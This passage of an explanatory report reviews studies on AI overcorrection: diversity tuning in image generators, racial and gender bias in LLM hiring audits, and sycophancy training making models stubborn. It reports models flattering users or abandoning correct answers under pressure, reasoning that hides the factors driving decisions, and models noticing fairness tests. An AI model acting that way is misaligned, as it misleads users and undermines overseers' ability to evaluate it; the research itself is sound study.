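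The instructions made DALL·E 3's pictures more diverse in 55% of the cases involving race. Accuracy fell in 64% of those and didn't fall in the rest.

For the last two rows of the table, a language model used Wikipedia passages to add information about the participants to the prompt. This made DALL·E 3 more accurate than it was with no diversity instruction. Asking the language model to reason step by step without the passages was less effective. Wan and colleagues describe how it could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to include women anyway.

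Friedrich and colleagues also found that checking the context helps. Their test has 20 prompts that leave race and gender open, such as "farmer", and 40 that fix one or the other, such as "pope" or "samurai". It measures precision, the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, and recall, the share of the groups belonging there that the model shows. For gender, a model that draws only male CEOs has perfect precision but 50% recall, while one that draws both male and female popes has perfect recall but 50% precision.

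Eight of the nine generators the researchers tested rarely drew the wrong groups but often left out groups that belonged. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but lower precision, because it also diversified prompts that should have had a fixed answer. The researchers tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering the pictures towards randomly chosen races and genders, regardless of the prompt, led to the same kind of mistake as Firefly's. The correction that worked best had a language model judge which attributes the prompt left open and then rewrite the prompt to match.

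OpenAI's own figures suggest that diversity and accuracy can improve together. For prompts about individuals, the share of white people fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with its successor, 4o image generation. For prompts with a historically fixed answer, such as "the founding fathers", the share of pictures with the expected attributes rose from 92% to 97%. The two generators differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused either change.

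### What do current generators draw?

Most audits from 2025 and 2026 still find the original bias, whichever baseline they use. Gupta and Brown compared generated images with US workforce figures. The newer Stable Diffusion XL was worse than version 1.5, drawing 81% men and leaving women 31 points below the workforce figure. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was better, with 70% men and a 20-point shortfall for women. There were a few exceptions, such as pilots. Women are 9% of US pilots but made up 12% to 20% of those drawn by the three older models. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium their share fell to 2%.

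The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Midjourney generated men in 74% of 134 pictures for *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated images of people. The share was 82% when the prompt named an occupation and 66% when it described the work instead.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, compared AI-generated faces with the world's population. They generated 1,000 portraits of "a person" with each of eight open models, four Western and four Chinese. Most models produced too many white faces, and in six of them more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old. Young Black women made up an average of 1.3% of the faces, a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. Testing for race, gender or age alone would not have shown how rare this combination was.

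Google's later image model shows no sign of the 2024 diversity rule. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people in each model's pictures were white, far above white people's share of the US or world population. Gemini's pictures showed mostly women, while GPT's showed mostly men.

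This is weak evidence against a lasting residue. The model is newer than the one behind the 2024 pictures, and Balestri used Google's developer interface, which may not include the app's instructions. No comparable measurements exist from before and after the pause, so it is impossible to tell whether Google's retreat from the diversity rule brought the old bias back or the new model never had the rule.

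OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report tests for harmful content but give no figures on demographic representation or historical accuracy.

### What should a neutral prompt return?

Few people defend the images of the 1943 soldiers, though The Decoder raised the argument that image generators aren't meant for historical accuracy. The disagreement over prompts such as "a doctor" is harder to resolve.

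Supporters of diversity tuning point out that a generator has to choose a person's race and gender when the user doesn't. Raghavan argued that people around the world use Gemini and may not want to see only one ethnicity. OpenAI wants its generators to show a relevant range of people rather than always showing the most common kind, and hopes to eventually adapt this range to the user's location. It also says its data don't imply a single correct balance. Leaving a model untuned doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Women hold 48% of US jobs in the broad category that Gupta and Brown used for scientists, but made up only 1% to 18% of the scientists that the Stable Diffusion models drew.

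Opponents object that diversity tuning changes what the user asked for, often without the user's knowledge. OpenAI concedes that automatic rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against the user's preferences. The programmer John Carmack responded to the Gemini images by calling on companies to publish their instructions and filters. Showing demographic groups in equal shares can also be inaccurate, since many occupations are far from balanced. Smith and colleagues criticise automated audits for using equal shares as a target without justification.

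People disagree partly about whether to judge a generator by one picture or many. A single picture of a scientist can reasonably show a man or a woman. But if a generator always drew the more common gender, it would never show a female scientist, even though almost half of scientists are women. Matching workforce figures would avoid this, but only for occupations in countries with good data. No equivalent figure exists for "a person" when users live all over the world.

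### The US government's response

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It says a model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because "it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links its examples to Gemini and to Meta's Imagine. If the order means Gemini, it attributes the changes to training, but Google's explanation never established that training was the cause.

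The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers to factual questions, including historical ones. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order also criticises "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", but it doesn't define unmanipulated output. A developer who raised the share of women in a generator's pictures of scientists from 10% to 48% would be deliberately changing representation, but would also bring the pictures closer to US workforce figures.

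The order cites pictures, but its purchasing rule covers only models that generate text. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2025), asked agencies to apply similar documentation requirements to image tools "where practicable". He gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) circulated its own policy document on the principles that May.

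The guidance lets agencies ask sellers for their system prompts, details of training and any changes made by intermediaries, but these requests are optional. Such information could have shown where Gemini's diversity rule was. The required documents include an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, but a system card can omit demographic representation altogether, as OpenAI's cards from 2026 do.

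## Have language models swung to the opposite bias in hiring decisions?

The correct behavior is clearer in hiring than in image generation. People can disagree about who should appear in a picture of "a doctor", but US law forbids employers from treating applicants differently because of their race or sex. Applicants with the same qualifications should get the same answer, so a consistent gap between races or sexes, in either direction, is a bias.

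In correspondence experiments, researchers look for such gaps by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's identity, usually the name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points compared with distinctively White ones. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, though some companies favoured men and others women.

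If fairness training overcorrected language models, early models should share the employers' preference for White names and later models should prefer Black names. An audit from June 2026 found almost exactly this pattern, but the evidence that fairness training caused the change is much weaker.

### From White names to Black names

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models to act as a hiring manager for 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model was shown all 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to giving that candidate a phone interview.

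Only the pairs that got two different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The gap is

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=0.0212$$

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. In the other 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer.

This is very close to the 2.1-point gap that Kline and his co-authors found among employers, but GPT-3.5-turbo was much less selective, approving 91% of candidates. A two-point gap is about 9% of employers' contact rate for Black applicants, but little more than 2% of the model's approval rate for them.

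None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and seven clearly favoured Black names. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also favoured Black names, but so slightly that the result could be chance, given that fourteen models were tested. The other four showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias by comparing 48,048 pairs on each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one to favour men, and ten of the twelve later models favoured women. The table gives results for eight models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White or male candidates, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be zero.

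| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

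Among OpenAI's three models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male candidates, GPT-4o mini favoured Black and female candidates, and GPT-5.4 mini favoured neither. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed the models past neutral and then improved. But the models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between them.

GPT-5.4 mini may have been influenced by names even though it showed no racial gap. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, almost twice as many as GPT-4o mini, but 871 of these favoured the White candidate and 904 the Black one. Some of the differences may be random variation in the model's answers. In the rest, the name would have changed the decision without consistently helping either race.

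Gao and colleagues also argue that a common mechanism shifted racial and gender preferences together, because models that favoured Black names tended to favour women too, but their figures give this little support. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across all thirteen models, and it disappears without GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names but only a modest one for women, while Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no significant racial gap.

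OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, which is hard to explain because both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of profile.

### Did the early models favour White men?

The evidence for a swing depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, because it was the only 2023 model in the audit. Other researchers got different results from models of about the same age.

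In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) made eight versions of each application from 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. They asked eight models, including Claude 2 from 2023 and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, to rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, moved the job to a mostly White district or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

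OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 between the version Gao and colleagues tested and this one. The task may also matter, since rating a teacher's full application is different from giving a one-word answer about an entry-level candidate. Either way, the finding that GPT-3.5 favoured White men describes one version in one test.

Other early audits add to the confusion:

- Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found both positive and negative discrimination in Claude 2.0, depending on the setting.
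- Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry.
- An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. According to their own summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.
- Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. The University of Washington reports that these favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time.

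The bias against Black men is especially hard to explain as part of a general push towards disadvantaged groups, because a model with that bias has moved past neutral on gender but not on race.

In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that the disparities are an overcorrection caused by post-training meant to correct bias, but they didn't test this. Comparing models from different years can't test it, because developers change the pretraining data, model size and post-training all at once. Comparing a tuned model with its base model would be a better test.

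### Comparing models before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared 20 instruction-tuned models (models after post-training) with 9 base models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They matched ten of the tuned models with the base models they came from. Two of the ten, both versions of Qwen3 30B, share a base model.

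The researchers built candidate profiles from US data on the skills, education and experience each occupation requires, and had GPT-4o turn them into résumés. The résumés didn't use names, but each stated the candidate's gender, race (Black or White) and whether they reported a disability. Each model made 70,800 choices, each between two résumés for the same job.

The candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

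$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})}=\beta_{\text{female}}\Delta_{\text{female}}+\beta_{\text{Black}}\Delta_{\text{Black}}+\beta_{\text{disabled}}\Delta_{\text{disabled}}+\text{qualifications}+\text{order}$$

Each Δ is the difference between the two candidates. If A is a woman and B is a man, for example, Δ for "female" is 1. Each β is a log discrimination ratio, positive if the model favours the group and negative if it penalises it. The tuned models' average β for women was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, they chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times in 100.

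The table converts the averages to percentages. The figures for employers come from a review of 169 correspondence experiments in several countries.

| Candidate | Base models | Tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black rather than White | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled rather than non-disabled | −3% | −6% | −41% |

Every tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The results for disability varied by model, but on average the models penalised disabled candidates.

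In the matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These are large increases from a very small base. For women, the log ratio rose from 0.0255 to about 0.126, which raises the chance of choosing the woman from 50.6% to 53.2%.

Tuned models therefore have the opposite racial bias to human employers. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, and the tuned models leaned further the same way, so post-training didn't reverse a bias in the models. This is evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that models learn a preference for White candidates from their pretraining data and that post-training then reverses it. It doesn't rule the suggestion out, because a model may react differently to a name than to a stated race.

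How much the models differ from employers also depends on which study of employers they are compared with. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the penalty for Black names was about 9%, far below the review's 32%. And an employer deciding whom to contact can accept or reject both applicants in a pair, while the models had to choose one.

### Stronger bias or better judgement?

Qualifications explained almost none of the base models' choices, which suggests that the models often picked a résumé more or less at random. Random answers hide a model's preferences and so shrink every weight in the regression. Post-training taught the models to do what the prompt asked, and the weights on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%. The weights on race and gender might have risen for the same reason.

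One way to check is to measure each demographic effect against the weight that the same models gave to a year of education. These figures follow from the regression results for the matched pairs:

| Candidate | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Worth 1.2 extra years | Worth 1.3 extra years |
| Black | Worth 0.9 extra years | Worth 1.0 extra years |
| Disabled | Costs 1.6 years | Costs 0.9 years |

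By this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the disability penalty shrank. Education's weight rose more than that of any other qualification, so comparing against education gives the smallest increases. Relative to the other qualifications, the advantage grew by 16% to 48% for women and by 21% to 53% for Black candidates, while the disability penalty shrank in every case.

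Most of the fivefold increase therefore seems to come from greater responsiveness in general. Post-training may also have added some weight on race and gender, but the base models' weights on them are too uncertain to say how much. Either way, applicants face a tuned model that favours women and Black candidates in more of its choices than a base model does. But greater general responsiveness could give a model this bias even if its developer had never tried to make it fairer.

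Wang, Shen and Thaler describe their matched pairs as causal evidence about alignment. That is reasonable if "alignment" means all the training that turned the base model into the tuned one. But that training includes instruction following, conversation, coding and safety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any fairness training.

### Why did disabled candidates do worse?

A general push to favour disadvantaged groups should have helped disabled candidates too. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open data. They had language models classify the 110,295 examples labelled as safety data in one of its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets. Human checks agreed with the classifications at least 97% of the time.

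Disability came up almost as often as the other subjects, in 4.6% of the examples compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider in examples about how people perceive or treat the group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. In examples with arguments for the group's equal standing, it appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

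The researchers then changed one label on a résumé, such as from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. In Olmo 3 32B, post-training shifted this effect at the last layer by +0.440 for being Black, +0.267 for being female and −0.083 for being disabled. Disability also had the least favourable shift, averaged across layers, in Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 72B.

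The internal measurements show that the difference exists inside the model, but they can't show where it came from. By the last layer, the measurement is also close to the model's final choice, so it is partly a second measure of the same behaviour.

The data explanation also has gaps. Having fewer examples about disability could explain why disabled candidates gained less from post-training, but not why their penalty grew. Greater responsiveness could explain that, because it would magnify the small penalty already present in the base models. Examples about the treatment and equality of racial groups were also more common than those about gender, yet the tuned models as a whole favoured women more than they favoured Black candidates. Researchers could test the explanation by retraining Olmo 3 with more examples about disability, or without the ones about race and gender, and repeating the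 hiring test, which Wang, Shen and Thaler didn't do.

They did find that missing information hurts disabled candidates in particular. The tuned models chose disabled candidates about 7% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled ones when the résumé listed work experience, and about 11% less often when it listed none. Women's advantage also shrank when no experience was listed, from about 15% to 10%, which wouldn't happen if the models simply gave women a fixed bonus. Economists see a similar pattern in human employers who fill gaps in an application with assumptions about the applicant's group.

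The right target is also less obvious for disability. The law requires employers to ignore race and sex, but US disability law also requires them to make reasonable accommodations. A model trained to ignore identity would meet only part of the disability standard.

### Do realistic prompts change the result?

The prompts in these audits are much simpler than the ones a company would use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this matters. With a simple prompt that told the model not to discriminate, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

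The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the bias remained after they removed those phrases. It disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt asked them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

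This is the best evidence that a simple test can miss a reversed bias. It doesn't show that the bias came from training, though, because the main tests always included anti-discrimination instructions in the prompt. Those instructions may have pushed the models too far, and the gap varied with their wording. Running the realistic prompts without any such instruction would help separate the effect of training from the effect of the instructions.

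### The newest models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used hiring, lending and medical cases in which only the applicant's name changed. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference. In hiring, the callback gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out a gap larger than about half a point.

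Black candidates received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as race. When the models ranked four people, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place.

A model could look fair in such a test because it recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equally every time, and usually wrote afterwards that the request was a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. The researchers therefore disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications as well. The models then rarely mentioned fairness, and their hiring rankings still showed no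 racial gap.

These results fit the last step in OpenAI's sequence, from a reversed bias to none, but they are not conclusive. The hiring test used only 12 base résumés, and its short prompts left out the company details that elicited bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Qwen3.5 also favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, so a model can show a gap in one test even when a group of models that includes it shows none in another.

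Two other studies from late 2026 had similarly mixed results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias between groups when models compared résumés with a clear job description. There were exceptions. For example, the model Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic male names and 85 under South Asian female ones. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used more artificial tasks and found that all the models it tested preferred female-associated names, but also stereotypically White ones.

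The direction of a bias can depend on what the model is deciding. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. GPT-4o mini, which had favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' audit, estimated that men would earn $899 more on average.

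Part of that gap arose because the male résumés used words such as "technical" where the female ones used words such as "understanding". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they acted as a senior expert. A developer who checked only interview decisions could conclude that a model favours women, and correcting for that could widen the pay gap.

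## Does training against flattery make models stubborn?

Users are sometimes right, so a model should change a wrong answer when a user supplies good evidence, but keep a correct one when a user merely objects. Training small open models to keep correct answers often makes them worse at accepting justified corrections, although adding examples of justified changes prevents much of the damage. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, resists well-supported claims as well as unsupported ones, but the available tests can't establish whether training against sycophancy caused this.

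### Why preference training rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy to the people who compare answers. When a user states a false belief, raters may prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it, because agreement feels supportive or because they share the mistake. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher, and RL makes the model more likely to agree.

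In an idealised version of RLHF, the size of the shift follows a simple rule:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})}=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})}\times\frac{\text{average of }e^{kr}\text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of }e^{kr}\text{ over correcting answers}}$$

Here r is an answer's reward, and k measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and agreeing answers always score one point more than corrections. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 40% if k is 1 and 65% if k is 2.

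To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

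Some sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, including Tülu 3. Every base model shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But when the user simply objected to an answer the model had already given, base models largely kept it, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base model did. Giving in during a conversation therefore seems to come from post-training, which makes it a natural target for a later correction.

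### Two reasons to change an answer

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that a simple count of changed answers would combine. In its example of unsupported yielding, a model correctly answers that Brendan Canty is a musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user doubts it without giving a reason. In its example of rational updating, a model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of Violin Concerto No. 1, then changes its answer to Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto.

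The two rates use different sets of questions:

$$R_{\text{yield}}=\frac{\text{correct answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{all correct first answers}}$$

$$R_{\text{update}}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{all wrong first answers}}$$

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. A model that never changes its answer scores zero on both, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measures only yielding.

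The researchers tested four open models on four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). To apply pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned an average of 70.5% of its correct answers, while Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1%. When given a note with evidence for the right answer, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their errors on average. All four did worse when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

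### Training a model to resist

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways. The first used pairs in which the preferred response kept a correct answer under pressure, the second used pairs in which it changed a wrong answer after evidence, and the third used both sets. The table shows the percentage-point changes in Llama 3.1 8B after the first and third kinds of training. The updating columns give the result when a note is presented as a reference, then when the same note is presented as the user's opinion.

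| Dataset | Yielding, resistance training | Updating, resistance training | Yielding, combined training | Updating, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5, +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9, +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3, −0.2 |

Resistance training reduced yielding on every dataset, but on EX-FEVER it also removed most of the model's ability to learn from evidence. Before training, a note with evidence had led the model to correct about 80% of its errors. This is an exaggeration in the sense used earlier, because the model resisted messages that contained proof as if they were empty objections. The true-or-false format may have made this worse, since giving in and accepting a correction both mean switching to the other answer, and a model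 can stop giving in by never switching.

On EX-FEVER, combined training kept most of the reduction in yielding without any loss of updating. The damage there was therefore avoidable, and came largely from training examples that showed the model when to hold firm but never when to change. On AQuA, however, combined training made the model yield more. Across all four models, combined training left at least one measure worse in 7 of 16 cases.

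Resistance training worked in 12 cases, and Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of them. They include any decline, however small. Llama's TruthfulQA result counts because one updating score fell by 3.0 points, or about two questions in a test set of 120. But in five of the nine cases, an updating score fell by more than ten points.

Qwen3 didn't fit the pattern, because resistance training with DPO made it yield more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Its behaviour moved away from the target from the start, so this isn't an overcorrection. SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs reduced Qwen3's yielding on three of the datasets, so the examples alone can't explain the failure. Qwen3 yielded little before training, but that doesn't explain why DPO made it yield more.

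None of these models went through another round of training afterwards. The experiment shows that a correction can cause stubbornness, but not how long the stubbornness lasts.

### Do yielding and updating share the same machinery?

The trade-off may arise because the same parts of a model produce both yielding and updating. Ma and colleagues ranked each model's neurons by how much they contributed to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, the two top-50 lists had between 32 and 45 neurons in common, far more than chance would produce.

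Part of that overlap may come from the method. Both rankings compare the model's internal state after a second message with its state without one, so neurons that respond to any follow-up could appear in both, even if they don't influence whether the model yields or updates.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a more direct test by removing weights. They collected 512 examples in which a model gave in to a user, separately for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on the sycophantic answer, and so make that answer less likely:

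$$\text{effect of removing }w\approx-w\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}$$

They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest effects to zero, out of billions in each model. The examples they used to choose the weights contained no claims from experts, textbooks or other sources.

On new questions with the original wording, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Zeroing 1,000 other weights of similar size in the same parts of the model had no effect. The pruned models also became less responsive to good sources. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the claimed answer, measured in log-odds.

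| Claim | Llama, before and after pruning | Qwen, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59, 3.63 | 16.37, 9.42 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14, 2.86 | 24.86, 18.72 |

Pruning weakened the useful response more than the harmful one in Llama (53% versus 35%), but less in Qwen (25% versus 42%).

Yielding and updating could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how sure a model is of its answers. The pruning experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers intervened on one behaviour and the other changed too. General damage from pruning is an unlikely explanation, since both models kept most of their scores on standard tests and could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

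When the researchers repeated the selection using claims from reliable sources, only about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used different examples of sycophancy. A more selective correction may therefore be possible. It is unclear whether ordinary training against sycophancy acts on these weights.

Pruning also had little effect on flattery in the everyday sense. Llama gave overly positive feedback on users' work 49.4% of the time before pruning and 49.9% after. The trade-off concerns giving in on questions of fact and may not apply to praise.

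Another kind of intervention, steering, adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it writes. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama 3 8B towards disagreement and then tested both sides of each topic. On questions of taste, such as cats or dogs, the model had often agreed with whichever side the user took, and steering cut this flattering agreement by 89%. But it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Testing only the false side of each topic would have missed this drop.

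### Stubborn or confident?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tested four commercial models on multiple-choice questions that included a sentence in favour of one answer, and varied who supported that answer. The sentence favoured a wrong answer in the half of the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the right answer in the half it had first answered incorrectly.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Opus 5 barely distinguished between an unsupported opinion and a good source, and it often rejected corrections that it should have accepted, even though it did much better than Sonnet 5 on the usual measure of sycophancy.

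This could be a sign of overcorrection, but Opus 5 may simply be more confident in its answers. Yao and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. Suppose a model prefers answer A and someone suggests B. The model's firmness is the log of the ratio p(A)/p(B) before the suggestion, and the "push" is how much the suggestion reduces it:

$$\text{push}=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(A)}{p_{\text{before}}(B)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(A)}{p_{\text{after}}(B)}$$

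In a hypothetical case, one model assigns A five times the probability of B, and another assigns it 50 times the probability. A suggestion that divides both ratios by ten makes the first model switch to B, while the second still answers A. The second model looks stubborn even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad acknowledge that confidence could explain the differences between models. To control for this, they compared each model with itself, with and without an intervention to reduce sycophancy. Prompts that told commercial models to resist the user made them less willing to follow both users and credible sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87). For open models, where the researchers also tried steering, the correlation was 0.90. These comparisons rule out differences in confidence between models as the explanation, though an instruction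 to be assertive could itself make a model more confident.

The pruning results are harder to attribute to confidence, because they measure the push directly and show that it shrank. Ma and colleagues reported only how often answers changed, so their training could have made the models firmer, less responsive to evidence, or both. The experiments with planted opinions suggested that DPO can leave a model very sure of its answers. Either way, the training caused the drop in accepted corrections, because the same models had accepted more before it.

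Confidence in an answer also does surprisingly little to keep a model from giving it up under pressure. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that when a user merely questioned Qwen3 4B's correct answers, the model abandoned 11.3% of those to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Yao and colleagues found that when the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers they held firmly about as readily as those they held loosely. High confidence might therefore not be enough to explain why Opus 5 gives in so rarely, but both studies used small open models.

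No one has separately measured how firmly Opus 5 holds its positions and how much it pushes back, before and after Anthropic's training against sycophancy. That test would settle whether its stubbornness comes from an earlier correction, but until someone runs it, the link is only a guess.

### How far should a model move?

Even an unsupported opinion can be evidence, because users sometimes know things that the model doesn't. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to work out how far a model should move. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome X, and for the probability of seeing some evidence E if X is true and if it is false. The consistent new probability is

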